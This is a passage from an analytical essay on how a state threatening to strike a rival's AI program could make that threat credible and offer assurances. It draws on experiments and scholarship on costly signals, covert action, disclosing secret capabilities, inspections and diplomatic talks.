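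Nuclear powers also chose where to put their weapons. If they picked the allies most likely to be attacked, the deployments would look less effective than they were, for the same reason that believed threats can look weak in the historical record. A deployment is also only partly a sunk cost. Slantchev suggests American missiles in Western Europe as a possible example of a sunk cost, since they would hardly have affected the outcome of an all-out nuclear war, but Quek points out that much of the expense comes later. He roughly estimates that a NATO nuclear base with 20 warheads costs $260 million a year to maintain, and the risk of accidents continues as well.

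The study's findings on tying hands are encouraging for an AI enforcer, but they concern a different kind of threat. A state that keeps its promise to an ally fights after someone else has attacked, and its other allies are watching to see whether it does. An enforcer would have to fire first, at a country that had only trained a model. Its own public and allies might be relieved if it backed down. If so, it would not face the penalty that is supposed to tie its hands.

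### Experiments on who believes a signal

Quek argues that Fearon's two categories leave out two others. Installment costs are ones the state will keep paying, such as the upkeep of a base. Reducible costs are ones it pays now but can offset by carrying out the threat. For instance, a state that buys weapons in advance has already paid part of the cost of a war.

Reducible costs can matter even when they are small. In October 1962, Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo in Cuba. This did not improve his chance of winning a war, but it meant he had less to lose in one. Just before Khrushchev wrote on October 26 to propose a settlement, Soviet intelligence told him that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties.

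Paying part of the cost in advance also helps when the target is unsure how much a strike would cost. Suppose the bluffer with a stake of 10 has already paid 7 of the 16 that a strike would cost. The remaining 9 is less than its stake, so it would now strike, and its threat has become real, as with tied hands.

Quek tested all four mechanisms in December 2017 with 1,707 American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that X's signal carried one of the four kinds of cost. Quek randomly set the cost at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

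| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | Average rating at cost 2 | Average rating at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high sunk cost or a large penalty for backing down made a threat clearly more believable than a costless one. A low cost of either kind did not help, and ratings fell slightly, though the difference could be due to chance. This supports Fearon's idea that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. Reducible costs were the only kind that helped whether high or low, while even high installment costs had no clear advantage over a costless threat.

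In the zero-cost column, the average ratings ran from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how Quek described the signal, even though a signal that costs nothing is the same threat whatever category it belongs to. That gap is larger than the effect of high sunk costs or of tied hands. Comparisons within each row are therefore more reliable than comparisons between rows, and the table can't show that tying hands is more convincing than sinking costs.

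Sinking costs did worse in an earlier set of experiments. In 2016, Quek had people play a game for money in which some could pay to send a threat. Players he had randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to pay, as the theory predicts. Paying was therefore evidence of resolve, but receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. The signal cost only 2 on the same 10-point scale, so a more expensive one might have worked, but in theory 2 should have been enough to separate the two kinds of sender.

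In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon presented a hypothetical dispute to members of Israel's parliament and to ordinary citizens. Both sinking costs and tying hands made a threat more believable, and according to Quek, the leaders responded much as the public did. That similarity makes it harder to dismiss results from online volunteers on the grounds that governments might read signals better. This experiment is the most relevant of the group to an AI dispute, because real politicians would be judging the threat.

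Apart from the 2016 game, these experiments measured what people believed, not what they would do. A rise from 3.42 to 4.27 on Quek's scale doesn't show whether a target's estimate would move from 20 percent to 30 percent, which could stop a test, or from 40 to 50, which might make no difference. Quek also removed the countries' names, histories and military strength to isolate the effect of cost. A target in Beijing or Washington would know all of those things about the enforcer, but it would have to work out what the signal had cost, which Quek told his participants.

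## Signals and assurances a threatening state could use

A target that sees a costly signal might stop its program, but it could also hide its chips or attack first. An enforcer therefore has to consider whether the target would notice a signal, whether a bluffer would also send it, and how the target would react. No state is known to have sent such a signal over an AI program, so the evidence is again indirect.

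### Acts the target can see

The easiest step for a threatening state is to publish a limit on something visible, such as the number of advanced chips in one data center. The target would notice the limit and be less likely to cross it by accident. But a state that is bluffing can also publish a limit, so doing so is evidence of resolve only if the state's leaders would suffer for letting the target cross it.

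Any such number would also be somewhat arbitrary. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps and sees no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack. If the limit were 100,000 chips, the target could reasonably doubt that anyone would start a war over 101,000. It could also spread its chips over more sites, or put more effort into algorithms, which are harder to watch.

Visible preparations for a strike are expensive, but like other spending, they are weak evidence that a state that fears nuclear retaliation would carry out its threat. Making forces visible can also make them vulnerable. Bombers at a forward base are easy to notice and easy to attack, while a submarine is hard to attack but can't serve as a signal if nobody knows it is there. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues have warned that mutual threats against AI programs could produce a "hair-trigger balance of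 AI terror". Forces that looked ready to strike at any moment would add to that danger.

An enforcer could instead prepare to survive retaliation. Quek's example is building bomb shelters, which costs money now but reduces losses in a war. A large shelter program would be easy to notice, and a bluffer that copied it would become a little more willing to fight. However, the target might see shelters and missile defenses as preparation for an attack. No realistic number of shelters would keep losses low in a nuclear war between AI powers.

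The AGI Rideout strategy shows why resilience is hard to interpret. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to build a more resilient AI industry and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They want to deter conflict and keep American leaders' options open, not to signal willingness to strike. They say the strategy is not meant to win the AI race or restrict its pace.

A state that can live with a rival's AGI has less reason to attack it. The bluffer from earlier would lose 10 from the rival's program and 16 from striking it. If resilience cut its loss from a strike to 9, it would become willing to strike. But if resilience also cut its loss from the program to 6, it would still do nothing. The target would see the spending on resilience, but not which of these effects was larger.

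Economic measures have a similar weakness. An enforcer could forbid its companies to sell chips or cloud services to the target and accept the lost business. The target would notice quickly, and the losses would suggest that the enforcer's leaders take the program seriously. But a government that would never use force has an especially strong reason to use trade measures, so the target might conclude that the enforcer would go no further. The restrictions would also give the target more reason to make its own chips. Still, trade measures are much less likely than a deployment to start a war, and the enforcer can lift them as a reward for compliance.

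### Covert action as a message

A state can sometimes use covert action to communicate with a rival, because an operation kept secret from the public may still be visible to the rival. Sabotage conveys nothing, however, if the target mistakes it for an equipment failure. Carson and Yarhi-Milo's *Covert Communication* (2017) cites Richard Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia as a sign that leaders have used covert action to convey their intentions and coerce adversaries, and also studies Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan.

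O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, summarizes three reasons why a covert act can show resolve: it uses up resources the state can't recover, it risks escalation, and it can get leaders into trouble at home. Sabotaging a training run could do all three. The enforcer might lose access to a network that its spies had spent years penetrating, the target might retaliate, and the enforcer's legislature might object if it found out.

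O'Rourke finds the argument persuasive overall but points out that each of these costs and risks is usually greater when a state acts openly. A state that acts covertly might therefore be showing that it isn't very committed. She counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and only six overt ones. In some of the covert cases, such as those in Eastern Europe, Washington ruled out open intervention because it feared a world war. In most, she found, American leaders thought the stakes were too low to justify sending troops.

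A target that discovered sabotage would likewise not know whether the enforcer cared a great deal but feared a war, or didn't care enough to do more. Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that when a state clearly can't act openly, its rival will compare the covert act with doing nothing, and so will be more impressed by it. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help an enforcer that is threatening a strike, because the sabotage would look resolute only if the target had already ruled out an open attack.

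O'Rourke also thinks the case studies sometimes feel circular, since a covert intervention seems mainly to show that the state was willing to intervene covertly. This suggests that sabotaging an AI program is good evidence that more sabotage will follow, but much weaker evidence that a missile strike will.

One clear advantage of secrecy is that it can help rivals avoid escalation. According to Lawfare, a law and national security site, a book by Carson shows that rival powers often knew about each other's secret operations and helped to keep them secret so that wars would not escalate. For example, Soviet and American pilots fought each other during the Korean War. A target that found sabotage in its data centers could likewise stop the project and blame technical problems, which would be easier than giving in to a public ultimatum.

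### The risk of revealing secret access

An enforcer with secret access to the target's networks could try to deter it by revealing that access. But *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) explains that some military capabilities stop working once a rival learns about them. A new missile still works after it is revealed, but a cyberattack may depend on a flaw that the rival can then fix. The target may not believe the enforcer's claim of access without a demonstration, which could let the target find the flaw and close it.

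The United States kept quiet for this reason in the 1960s, when it was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, who took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover some of the tracking ability they had lost.

Governments sometimes reveal secrets of this kind. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long find that a state is more likely to do so when it could duplicate the capability and when it doubts its rival can respond. In their earlier article, they suggest this may be why Washington released intercepted Soviet air defense communications in 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner. The intercepts were useful but not unique, and the Soviet Union would have found it expensive to change its whole communications system.

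A threatening state should usually keep secret a software flaw it finds in an AI laboratory's systems, because good engineers could fix it quickly. It could more safely reveal a weakness in the target's power equipment or chip supply, which might take years to correct. If it had several independent ways into a network, it could also reveal one and still have the others.

A threatening state might be able to show what it can do without showing how. Holmes (2020) recommends this in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's later article. The United States seems to have done this in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked but misled them about the technology. A threatening state could sabotage a training run and then privately tell the target's government the exact minute the run began to fail. That would establish who was responsible without describing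 the method, though the target's engineers would immediately start looking for it.

Holmes adds that a weapon kept completely secret may work badly because nobody has practiced with it under realistic conditions, which gives the enforcer one more reason to doubt that its own cyberattack would work.

A state can tie its own hands by publicizing its cyber operations. American officials disclosed operations against Iran and Russia, and before the 2020 elections they told reporters they were developing information warfare tactics aimed at senior Russian leaders. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) argues that the government could not easily back away from such declarations without losing credibility. An enforcer could commit itself to a cyberattack on an AI program in the same way, but the target would learn little about the enforcer's willingness to use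 missiles.

### Why a believed threat also needs an assurance

A threat can fail even when the target fully believes it. Schelling pointed out that a warning such as "one more step and I shoot" works only if it comes with a promise not to shoot if the person stops. In a dispute over AI, the threatening state has to assure the target that it won't attack or make further demands if the target complies.

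The testing threshold shows how much this matters. In the original example, with G = 10 and L = 30, the target held back at a 30 percent chance of a strike because going ahead was worth −2. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the enforcer will strike after the target complies, complying is worth −3, and the target should go ahead. When a is the chance of a strike after compliance, the testing threshold becomes

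(G + a × L) / (G + L)

With a at 10 percent, the threshold rises from 25 to 32.5 percent. With a at 50 percent, it is 62.5 percent.

A signal can show resolve and still make a test more attractive. Suppose a deployment raises the target's estimate of the chance of a strike from 20 to 30 percent. A target that feels safe complying would now stop. But if the same deployment convinces the target that it faces a 10 percent chance of attack whatever it does, the chance of a strike needed to make it stop rises above 30 percent, and it goes ahead.

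Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), argue that military power makes a state's threats more believable, because the state can punish defiance more easily, but makes its promises less believable, because the state can also make new demands more easily. They do not claim to know which effect is larger. They cite the argument that Saddam Hussein had little reason to comply with American demands in 2002 and 2003 if he thought Washington would remove him anyway. Muammar Gaddafi did give up Libya's nuclear program, after repeatedly seeking assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against his government.

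According to Cebul and colleagues, a powerful state can compensate with a reputation for restraint, earned by keeping its agreements and not making further demands. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to islands administered by Japan. They randomly varied which country was stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam or pressed for more concessions.

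In a survey of ordinary Americans about a Chinese demand over an island, respondents found China's threats more believable and its promises less believable when China was stronger. A record of restraint made its promises more believable, and respondents were more willing to accept the demand when they believed both the threats and the promises. The survey is useful evidence about how people think, but respondents risked nothing by answering, and an island is easier to give up than a technology that might decide the balance of power. A state threatening to strike AI programs also has no record of leaving compliant ones alone, so it would have to rely on its reputation from other agreements.

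### Whether weak promises cause wars

In 2010, the political scientist Todd Sechser made a related argument that he called Goliath's curse. A weak state may fight a strong one that it can't beat, because giving in would invite more demands and fighting would earn it a reputation for toughness. Cebul and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that the weak state expects more demands whatever it does, so it might as well hold on to what it has.

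Debs (2024), in the working paper *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, is skeptical of this whole line of reasoning. He objects that Sechser's result depends on the weaker state thinking a future dispute is more likely than the stronger state does, and that there is no clear reason why they should disagree in that way.

His larger objection is that a state that expects further demands can ask for more now. For example, two states might divide something worth 1 this year and again next year. The weak state could expect 0.6 in total from fighting this year, or 0.2 from fighting next year. It would accept 0.3 each year if the strong state could commit to those terms. Without that commitment, the weak state expects to be left with only 0.2 next year, so it will ask for 0.4 this year. Either way, the total is 0.6. The strong state's inability to keep a promise changes when it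 makes concessions, but gives it no extra reason to risk war.

Debs finds that an imbalance of power can still cause war when the strong state doubts the weak one's ability to fight. The strong state may then make a harsh offer, hoping the weak one will accept it or collapse, so that the strong state can avoid making concessions later. He illustrates this with the Pacific War of 1941 to 1945.

An enforcer should deliver something of value, such as lifting trade restrictions, before the target shuts anything down, so that the target depends less on promises. But Debs's model assumes that a state that accepts an offer is just as strong afterward. A target that stopped its AI program while the enforcer continued its own would become relatively weaker each year, and the enforcer could keep increasing its demands. The early benefits would have to compensate the target for all of that, and few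 governments would name an amount that was enough. So the assurance problem is probably more serious for AI than it is in his model.

### Promises that reduce the reason to strike

The state with the threatened program can also offer assurances. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think preventive war is especially plausible when a state will not or cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could make such a promise if it were about to take a commanding lead. They define restraint as deciding not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI made that easy.

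Spending money would not help the leading state prove that it is restrained. Suppose a preventive war would cost that state 20, and dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 20 to prevent the war. The aggressive one would pay up to 120, because preventing the war would also give it a chance at domination. It could therefore copy any signal that the restrained government was willing to pay for.

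Tying hands works only if the penalty for breaking the promise is larger than the gain from domination. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant United States might no longer care what other countries thought. Even if today's leaders are sincere, their successors might break the promise.

Patell and Guest propose modest near-term measures. American AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their systems should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and could supervise secret weapons programs more closely. Patell and Guest think each would probably be inadequate alone, but that several together might be enough.

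Patell and Guest also describe stronger mechanisms that they call speculative. In one, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control. It could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Another would use weapons built to fire only after an adversary had attacked. They think it very unlikely that Washington would accept such constraints today.

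The promise can work even if the rival still has plenty of distrust. If a rival would lose 20 from war and 50 from being dominated, it should attack only if it thinks domination is more than 40 percent likely. Measures that lowered its estimate from 50 to 35 percent would prevent the war. Patell and Guest are therefore more hopeful about rivals that are unsure what AI can do and what the United States wants than about rivals certain of the worst.

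Mazarr proposes that the United States and China give up the threat and formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would also watch the other closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and become resilient enough to retaliate after any attack. He calls this Resilient Equilibrium. In his view, the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, and MAIM reverses this by making a first strike part of the system.

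Mazarr admits that promises alone cannot solve the problem because there is too little trust. His plan also relies on AI advancing gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment looks like the last chance to act. He accepts that a sudden threshold could change how both governments behave.

Patell and Guest's measures would give an enforcer less to fear, and under Mazarr's proposal it would renounce the strike. Neither proposal makes a threat to strike more believable, so neither would help a government that still wanted to stop a rival's program by force. But a government that mainly wanted to be safe might no longer need the threat.

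### Whether inspection can serve both purposes

Inspection is the most promising way to support a threat and an assurance at the same time. In an earlier example, an enforcer noticed half of all violations and would strike in 40 percent of those cases, so a violator faced only a 20 percent risk of attack. Inspectors who caught 90 percent of violations would raise that risk to 36 percent, well above the original threshold, even if the enforcer were no more willing to strike. They would also let a target prove that it had complied, which would make an attack on it harder to justify and less likely to happen by mistake.

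Inspection can't protect a target from an enforcer that doesn't care what the inspectors find. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained to UN inspectors after the first Gulf War that however much Iraq complied, "we do not have any guarantee that you will not attack us again". Inspectors also learn where the target's facilities are, which would help an enforcer plan a strike.

The enforcer could answer this fear by depositing money or chips with a third country and agreeing to forfeit them if it attacked a program that inspectors had certified. Patell and Guest do not suggest using deposits this way, and the problems they find with deposits would remain. A deposit large enough to restrain a determined government might be too large for its politicians to accept.

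Inspection would work best for a limit on chips in known data centers. Patell and Guest warn that methods for verifying what an AI system can do are still at an early stage, and that anyone with access to a model can cheaply undo some of its safeguards after the inspectors leave. Ruling out secret projects might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. A limit on automated research would be even harder to verify.

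### What private talks can achieve

A state gives up little by issuing a private warning, so such warnings are weak evidence of resolve. Patell and Guest likewise regard private assurances as a standard example of cheap talk.

Talks can still prevent a strike that neither side wants. The two governments could agree on what counts as one training run, or one could explain to the other that a company had exceeded a limit without permission. Each has reason to tell the truth about such things if it wants to avoid an accidental war. Washington and Beijing could use their new dialogue for this.

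Patell and Guest add that regular meetings let a government find out whether its rival believes its promises, and whether that rival is considering an attack, while there is still time to do something more convincing. The two sides would also have to negotiate the details of inspections, early payments or deposits in talks. A target that refused to trust a private promise might still say in the same meeting what it would accept instead.
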